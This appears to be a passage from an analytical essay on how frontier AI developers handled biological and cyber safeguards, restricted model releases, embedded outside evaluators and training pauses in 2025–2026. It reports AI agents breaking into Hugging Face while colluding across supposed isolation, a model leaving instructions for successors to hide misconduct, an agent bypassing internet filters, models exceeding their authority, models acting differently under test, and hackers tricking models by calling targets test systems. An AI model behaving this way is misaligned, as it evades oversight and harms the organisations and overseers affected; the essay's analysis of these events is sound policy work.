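The new definition has some merit. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained people time but gave people with less training little help and sometimes hindered them. A test of biological knowledge alone could miss this. But the change also allowed a more capable model to get a milder rating. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro despite the milder rating.

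### xAI, Meta and downloadable models

The evidence that xAI matched these steps is weaker. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) described a policy of refusing requests that show a clear intent to cause serious harm, with particular emphasis on weapons. xAI repeated the policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, and found that this greatly reduced harmful answers. Anthropic already included training models to refuse such requests in its ordinary ASL-2 measures, so xAI's policy is not evidence that it had adopted anything like ASL-3.

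Meta's threshold depended on its rivals' models, so the more those models could help an attacker, the less likely Meta's own models were to reach it. Meta also let anyone download its Llama models, and it couldn't run filters on other people's computers. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights to pass the tests for ASL-3, because users could probably remove the safeguards by training the model further.

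The same limit applies to DeepSeek and every other developer that publishes weights, including OpenAI with gpt-oss. They can still remove dangerous material from the training data, or keep a model private if it proves too capable. In August 2025 downloadable models were probably somewhat behind those with the new safeguards, since even OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss had done worse than o3. A would-be attacker blocked by a filter at Anthropic may therefore have to use a weaker model until downloadable models catch up.

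### Whether Anthropic's example moved its rivals

Anthropic announced its safeguards first, but its example is unlikely to fully explain the other companies' announcements. OpenAI's biological monitor was running five weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4, and OpenAI described the safeguards on ChatGPT agent as the product of more than a year's work. Anthropic had also warned in February 2025, when it launched Opus 4's predecessor, that its next models might reach the threshold. The two companies, whose models had similar abilities, therefore foresaw the same danger in the same month.

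Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took advice from some of the same people. SecureBio advised Anthropic on how an attacker might use a model, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, and wrote some of the questions that Google DeepMind used. The Frontier Model Forum organised a meeting of experts that Anthropic drew on, and helped fund a laboratory trial that Google DeepMind later consulted. This shared advice could have led all three companies to similar safeguards even if none had paid attention to its rivals.

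Anthropic may still have influenced the details of OpenAI's safeguards. It had published research on its classifiers in January 2025, and it released its May report partly to help other companies build similar protections. In July OpenAI opened a reward programme for reports of universal jailbreaks in biology, as Anthropic had done. Anthropic's decision may also have made it awkward for OpenAI to rate a stronger model below "High". In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentioned the precautions Anthropic had taken a month earlier.

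In the first-mover reply's calculation, *q*₀, the probability that OpenAI would have acted without Anthropic's example, was already high by May 2025, so Anthropic can take only a small part of the credit for what OpenAI did in July. Anthropic deserves more credit for the framework OpenAI used to decide when to act, since Anthropic's 2023 policy probably influenced the limits in OpenAI's own policy.

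### Whether cheap safeguards prove anything

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the companies gave up very little. Anthropic's May report described the extra computing power its classifiers needed as only "moderate". None of the three companies reported delaying a launch to get the safeguards ready. Few customers ask detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, so filtering that subject is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a model. On this view, the episode provides almost no evidence about whether a framework would make a company stop training or give up a major product.

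The safeguards required more computing and sometimes hindered harmless use. Sharma and colleagues introduced Anthropic's method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) and reported that it added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In OpenAI's hard test set, about 35 per cent of what the reasoning model flagged was harmless, though the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower because OpenAI chose borderline examples for the test. OpenAI's expert testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent was needlessly cautious. Deep Think scored 9.9 per cent worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe. Google DeepMind attributed such losses to refusals of harmless requests, though not specifically to refusals about biology.

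The best answer to sceptics is that a safeguard's value depends on the harm it prevents, not its cost. A cheap filter that stops one serious attack does more good than an expensive gesture that stops none, and rivals are more likely to copy it. The frameworks also required work that the companies might otherwise have skipped. For example, OpenAI's "High" rating required a formal report on the safeguards, which the lower rating for o3 had not.

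That answer supports the usefulness of the safeguards, but the sceptic is right that they were a weak test of the frameworks. OpenAI put a monitor on o3 before its framework required one, and Google DeepMind kept its safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro after the alert had lapsed. Companies that take a precaution voluntarily are probably not giving up much. ASL-3 comes closer to a binding constraint, because it also required Anthropic to devote staff to security and accept controls on its employees.

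OpenAI has since made its safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate researchers. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery (OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026)). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which the company pays for trusted developers to use the model for work such as detecting outbreaks early. Vetting users lets a company keep strict filters for the public while still serving the scientists who most need detailed answers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't copy this approach because it doesn't control who has access to the model.

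## Restricted release of models with strong hacking abilities in 2026

Filters on hacking get in the way of ordinary programming, whereas filters on biology annoy few customers. An engineer checking a program before release and an attacker planning to break into it may use the same words to ask a model to find the program's security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic went beyond filtering and withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release.

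### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never required such a review before. In tests, the model found zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working exploits for them, all without human help. Zero-day flaws are ones the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, says these abilities would help attackers as well as defenders if anyone could buy access to the model.

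Anthropic therefore offered the model only to selected organisations, and only for cybersecurity. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names the launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The organisations were to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

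According to a footnote in the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restricted release. Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview for the dangers the policy covers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company held back its best model because of its hacking abilities, a danger for which it had published no threshold. Rivals could see what Anthropic did, but they had no written rule to copy and no stated test for when the restriction should end.

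### The 32-step network attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. The main exercise in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a simulated attack on a company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles that test one skill at a time, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

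A success rate of 30 per cent would be more alarming than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. Five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). However, three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once given initial access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

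### OpenAI's earlier programme for defenders

OpenAI had started restricting hacking abilities two months before Anthropic's announcement. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and Fortune quoted Sam Altman calling it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its framework. As with biology in 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and acted as a precaution.

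Under the arrangement described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), everyone could use the model, but automated monitors looked for suspicious security work and might interrupt it. Defenders could verify their identity to get past some of these restrictions, and security researchers could ask for an invitation to use more permissive models. OpenAI expected many developers, including publishers of open weights, to offer similar abilities soon, so it wanted defenders to have them first. OpenAI therefore used the premise that someone else will build it to decide who should get the ability early.

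OpenAI later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work, and limited it to the customers it had checked most thoroughly. With GPT-5.5, it again reduced refusals for verified defenders. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's closest rival, appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. By AISI's later count, it completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

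### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, moving from withholding a model to releasing one that refuses some uses. Withholding a model denies the public all its uses, including the harmless ones. A developer gives up much less by releasing a model with refusals, but it then depends on those refusals working.

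Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. When a user asks Fable 5 about hacking or certain subjects in biology and chemistry, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which is too weak to carry out the riskiest tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

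In April, Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on adequate safeguards. It had since built the rerouting system and had outsiders attack it. Defenders had also had two months with the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published a week before the launch, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced that the project would extend to about 150 more organisations. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 had narrowed Anthropic's lead, so withholding the model prevented less harm and lost more sales. Anthropic gave the safeguards as its reason for the launch, but it also had a competitive motive.

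The US government then imposed its own limits. Two weeks after the launch, Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release both models. An export-control directive interrupted access to Mythos 5 until officials approved its return for a set of American organisations. Because the government ordered the interruption, it does not count as restraint by Anthropic, which apologised to customers for it.

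Anthropic has kept the two product lines separate. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still described that model as limited to vetted organisations, while the public could use Fable 5.2, built on the same underlying model. Security teams can also apply for fewer restrictions on Anthropic's other models.

### What rivals adopted

On 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Because of the classification, OpenAI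 therefore limited which functions the public received and delayed the rest of the model by days.

Later in the autumn, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI says the model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Independent verification is limited, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

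| 2026 | Model | What the public could use | What vetted users could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | The model, with monitors that might block security work | The model with fewer blocks; more permissive models by invitation |
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Nothing | The model, for cybersecurity only |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The model, with some security requests refused | The model with fewer refusals; GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group |
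| June | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with risky requests sent to a weaker model | Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The model, refusing advanced hacking requests | Full abilities for a few testers, and later GPT-6 Cyber |

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Companies also restrict early access when they are short of computing power or want to fix faults before a wider launch. Without a stated reason or a published rule for admitting users, the restriction is weak evidence that Google was imitating another developer.

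Anthropic and OpenAI now both reserve their models' most dangerous functions for vetted users, but Anthropic did not start the practice. In the first-mover reply's arithmetic, *q*₀ was already close to one for OpenAI, which had the practice in place in February. If either company copied the other, it is more likely that Anthropic copied OpenAI, because OpenAI's arrangement came first and Anthropic's arrangement since June resembles it more than Anthropic's own arrangement of April. Both companies also had the same reason to act, because their models had become good at hacking at about the same time. Anthropic was the first to withhold a whole model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI did not do this with GPT-5.5, and did it with Astra for only a few days.

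GPT-2's restrictions ended after nine months, when OpenAI published the weights. The 2026 restrictions could last longer because the developers kept the weights private and charged for access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. But as in 2019, a developer outside the arrangement published a comparable model within months.

### How much time withholding bought

An attacker whom these restrictions stopped might only have to wait until an open-weight model caught up. In July AISI published its first estimate of how far such models trailed, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

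The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning.

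If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, counting from 7 April, an equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November. AISI warned against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps that open models might not match after the usual lag. A security executive told SC Media in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits, even though GLM-5.2 had slightly beaten Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw.

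The projection was about right if Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, is correct that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, reached Mythos Preview's level. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes a post he wrote a few weeks before 30 October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month. The weights were therefore released by about mid-September, some five months after Anthropic's announcement. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox.

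All the restrictions together gave defenders a five-month head start, but withholding the whole model accounted for only part of it. If Anthropic had released the model in April with refusals like Fable 5's, attackers would have gained at most 63 days, and only if they could get around the refusals. They might have managed this. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites reporting that in October hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic and two other companies. The hackers apparently got the models to help by presenting the targets as harmless test systems.

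Withholding may also have slowed imitators, though by how much is unknown. Rivals can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, but only if they can query the stronger model. Anthropic evidently worried about this, because Fable 5 also passes requests to the weaker model when they look like distillation.

A head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Each of the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners reported still needed a fix, which users then had to install. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw.

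On 20 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, announced two serious flaws that researchers had learned to exploit with AI. The maintainers published fixes the next day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, then detected millions of attempts to use the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the process used to fix PHP was too slow and manual to handle the number of flaws he expected.

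### Marketing and the choice of partners

Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic was suspected of advertising a product by calling it dangerous. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* called the model "much-hyped" and stressed that AISI could not determine whether it threatened well-defended systems. The best evidence against the suspicion is that AISI, which had nothing to sell, found a large improvement over every earlier model. The Decoder reported that the security company XBOW also confirmed the model's strength at analysing source code. The announcement could be both good publicity and accurate. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best model, though partners paid for usage beyond their credits.

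Lambert makes a more serious complaint, that the abilities were real but people exaggerated the harm they would do. He saw little public evidence of change in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release, and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos's weights had become public in April. By 30 October, after what some experts were calling "Black October", he was nervous about this view but largely kept it. His evidence isn't enough to support the claim about April, because by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, the makers of major operating systems and browsers had been using Mythos Preview for months to search their code for flaws. The lack of visible change in September may mean that the danger was small, or that this head start had reduced it.

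The list of partners raises a question of fairness, because some of the world's richest companies got the model first, including Google, which competes with Anthropic to build frontier models. Hospitals and local water companies didn't get it, although they may be less able to defend themselves. The argument for this choice is that the partners maintain software that everyone else depends on, so a repair to Windows also protects a hospital outside Project Glasswing. Adding partners would also have given attackers more chances to get the model.

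That is a good argument for starting with Microsoft, but it doesn't address software that a small organisation wrote for itself, or a bank's advantage over its smaller competitors. OpenAI's programme was open to a wider range of applicants from the start, because individuals could verify their identity automatically. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money, though even a free model is of limited use to a hospital with nobody to install the fixes.

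## Embedded evaluators and training pauses in late 2026

Limits on who may use a finished model don't control what it does while its developer is training and testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies let outsiders monitor training and testing, and that they slow this work down.

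### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The break-in at Hugging Face also worried him. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that ignored its instructions in the same way could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

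Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. Researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have. He argued that an extra year or two, if used well, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and he wanted their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Some of this coordination is legally difficult for competitors without government support. But Anthropic could admit outside evaluators without anyone else's agreement, and he committed the company to doing so immediately.

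An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, records and staff. Amodei promised a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that Anthropic followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training process were producing the behaviour the company intended. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

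Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, pointed out that outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The trouble at Hugging Face arose much earlier. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff.

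Training records can reveal things that no test of the finished model would. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone with the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

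Altman answered Amodei on the same day. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), he agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Such direct evidence that one developer's promise prompted another's is rare. OpenAI had already let outside researchers work on its premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably have given outsiders some access anyway. Anthropic's example seems to have led it to promise that the access would be continuous and similar to an employee's.

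Musk's post, "Dario is right", did not commit xAI to admitting embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, Google joined the other companies in a weaker agreement at the White House.

Employees of AI companies were also pressing for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to. A developer's staff can therefore push it in the same direction as a rival does, and without testimony from inside OpenAI, nobody can say how much each contributed to Altman's answer.

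Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A universal slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Embedded evaluators partly answer this objection because they don't work for the company, but their value depends on who chooses them and what they are allowed to see.

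### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

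Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his, but in practice the difference could be large. OpenAI describes its duty under the accord as accepting "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could satisfy that description by visiting once a year and reading documents that the company had prepared. An evaluator with an employee's access might find problems that staff had not thought to mention or had hoped to hide.

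The accord included Google, Meta and xAI, which had not joined the September pledges. It also gave OpenAI a promise that was easier to keep. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said the evaluators supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from it.

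### What the evaluators received

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was to give companies time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

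Apollo's team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI saw similar behaviour while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and misconduct from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside a model as it works (interpretability), will monitor training runs.

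The table compares these arrangements with the September promise. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| Who assesses | For how long | What they may see | Whom they may talk to | What they may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promised in September:** independent evaluators | Continuously | About what an employee could | About whom an employee could | – | – |
| **OpenAI:** Apollo, with six people | Four months | Code, data, training records and unfinished models relevant to agreed claims | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports, after redactions | – |
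| **OpenAI:** METR | – | Unfinished models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | Findings, after redactions | – |
| **OpenAI:** Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available | A report on released models only, after redactions | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing and workspace |
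| **OpenAI:** Goodfire | – | The inner workings of models during training | – | Lessons as the work proceeds | – |
| **Anthropic:** METR, Accenture and government institutes | – | "Employee-like" access, by Anthropic's account | – | METR has published findings, with much of the evidence withheld | – |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it and must also approve the people Transluce sends. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of how a company's models misbehave, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying those questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't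 look independent at all* (2026) reported.

The rule against publishing results on internal-only models is especially restrictive. Apollo had argued for embedding partly because some of the most severe risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Transluce will study at least one such model, and its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The committee can then act on a bad result, but the public, lawmakers and other developers won't learn about it unless the committee or OpenAI tells them.

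Apollo also agreed to publish what staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it agreed not to do so merely because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. That right makes a silent cover-up harder, but readers may still know that something is missing without knowing whether it matters.

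Mowshowitz said the largest gap was that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. But he welcomed the programme as a whole, because OpenAI had chosen credible organisations and given them worthwhile questions.

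The pilots are also a considerable advance on the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed out that the three investigators spent only six days on site. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With six people working for four months, the pilots should do better. OpenAI and Transluce also plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

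There is less evidence on whether Anthropic has delivered. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company says it works with METR, Britain's AISI and the American agency CAISSI, and gives evaluators access similar to an employee's. Its appointment of the consulting firm Accenture drew an objection about conflicts of interest. An assessor that hopes to win other business from a developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if the assessor's staff are honest. This problem would be smaller if an industry fund paid assessors a fixed fee, or if they took no fee, as Transluce has chosen to do.

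METR has already published one uncomfortable finding about Anthropic, that its progress in capabilities had almost doubled over the past year, mostly because the company used its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons, Diario TI reported, citing TechCrunch. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered employee-like access, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect. If he is right, OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise, and both companies then fell short of it for the same reason.

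### The dismissed researchers' criticism

OpenAI fired three safety researchers before it announced the pilots. All three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. He wrote that Altman's promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

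Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The assessors' published terms support Balesni and Korbak's main complaint, though both may resent their dismissal.

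Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, added that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees who notice a problem can therefore raise it freely with an assessor only if OpenAI has approved them for such conversations. The dismissals may make even approved employees cautious. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals, but staff elsewhere in the company can't easily check.

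OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can request official statements about what they have learned informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why access to Slack, which any new employee gets, had to wait.

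### Pauses after accidents

Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

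Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with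 summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

By 28 September OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Zuckerberg had disclosed two weeks earlier that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

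| Company | What it stopped | When | Reason | Whether it has ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | Yes |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Disclosed 31 August | Its own models' unauthorised actions | The training pause was for several weeks; unclear for the tests |
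| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Tool-using training, testing and use of its most capable models | Late September | An agent's escape from internet controls, or earlier probing of government sites | At least partly, by late November |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI has since rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

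The evidence that OpenAI resumed its work after September is indirect. Diario TI reported that by the end of November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for the ability to improve itself. OpenAI could hardly have reached that rating without testing the model, and such tests would normally involve tools. But the rating doesn't show when OpenAI resumed or which safeguards led it to do so.

Each company had its own reason to stop. Anthropic knew about its own breaches before OpenAI announced any pause, and OpenAI's September decision followed a new failure in its own training run. Meta's models had also broken safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A developer that can't control its agents also has legal reasons to stop. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents of lost control. Amodei's essay may have made it easier for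 OpenAI to announce the September pause without looking weak, but OpenAI would probably have had to act without it.

A pause by a company that had suffered no accident of its own would be better evidence of imitation. Google is the obvious candidate, but it did not pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), even though one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

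### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. No accident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In February it had dropped its written promise to pause, so its policy did not require the delay.

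Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but Diario TI reports that he admitted it was small relative to the race. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, the six-week delay equals nearly half of Anthropic's lead. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind, it equals between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead over them. These figures assume that a later start delays the finished model by the same amount, which may not be true if the extra preparation prevents problems during training.

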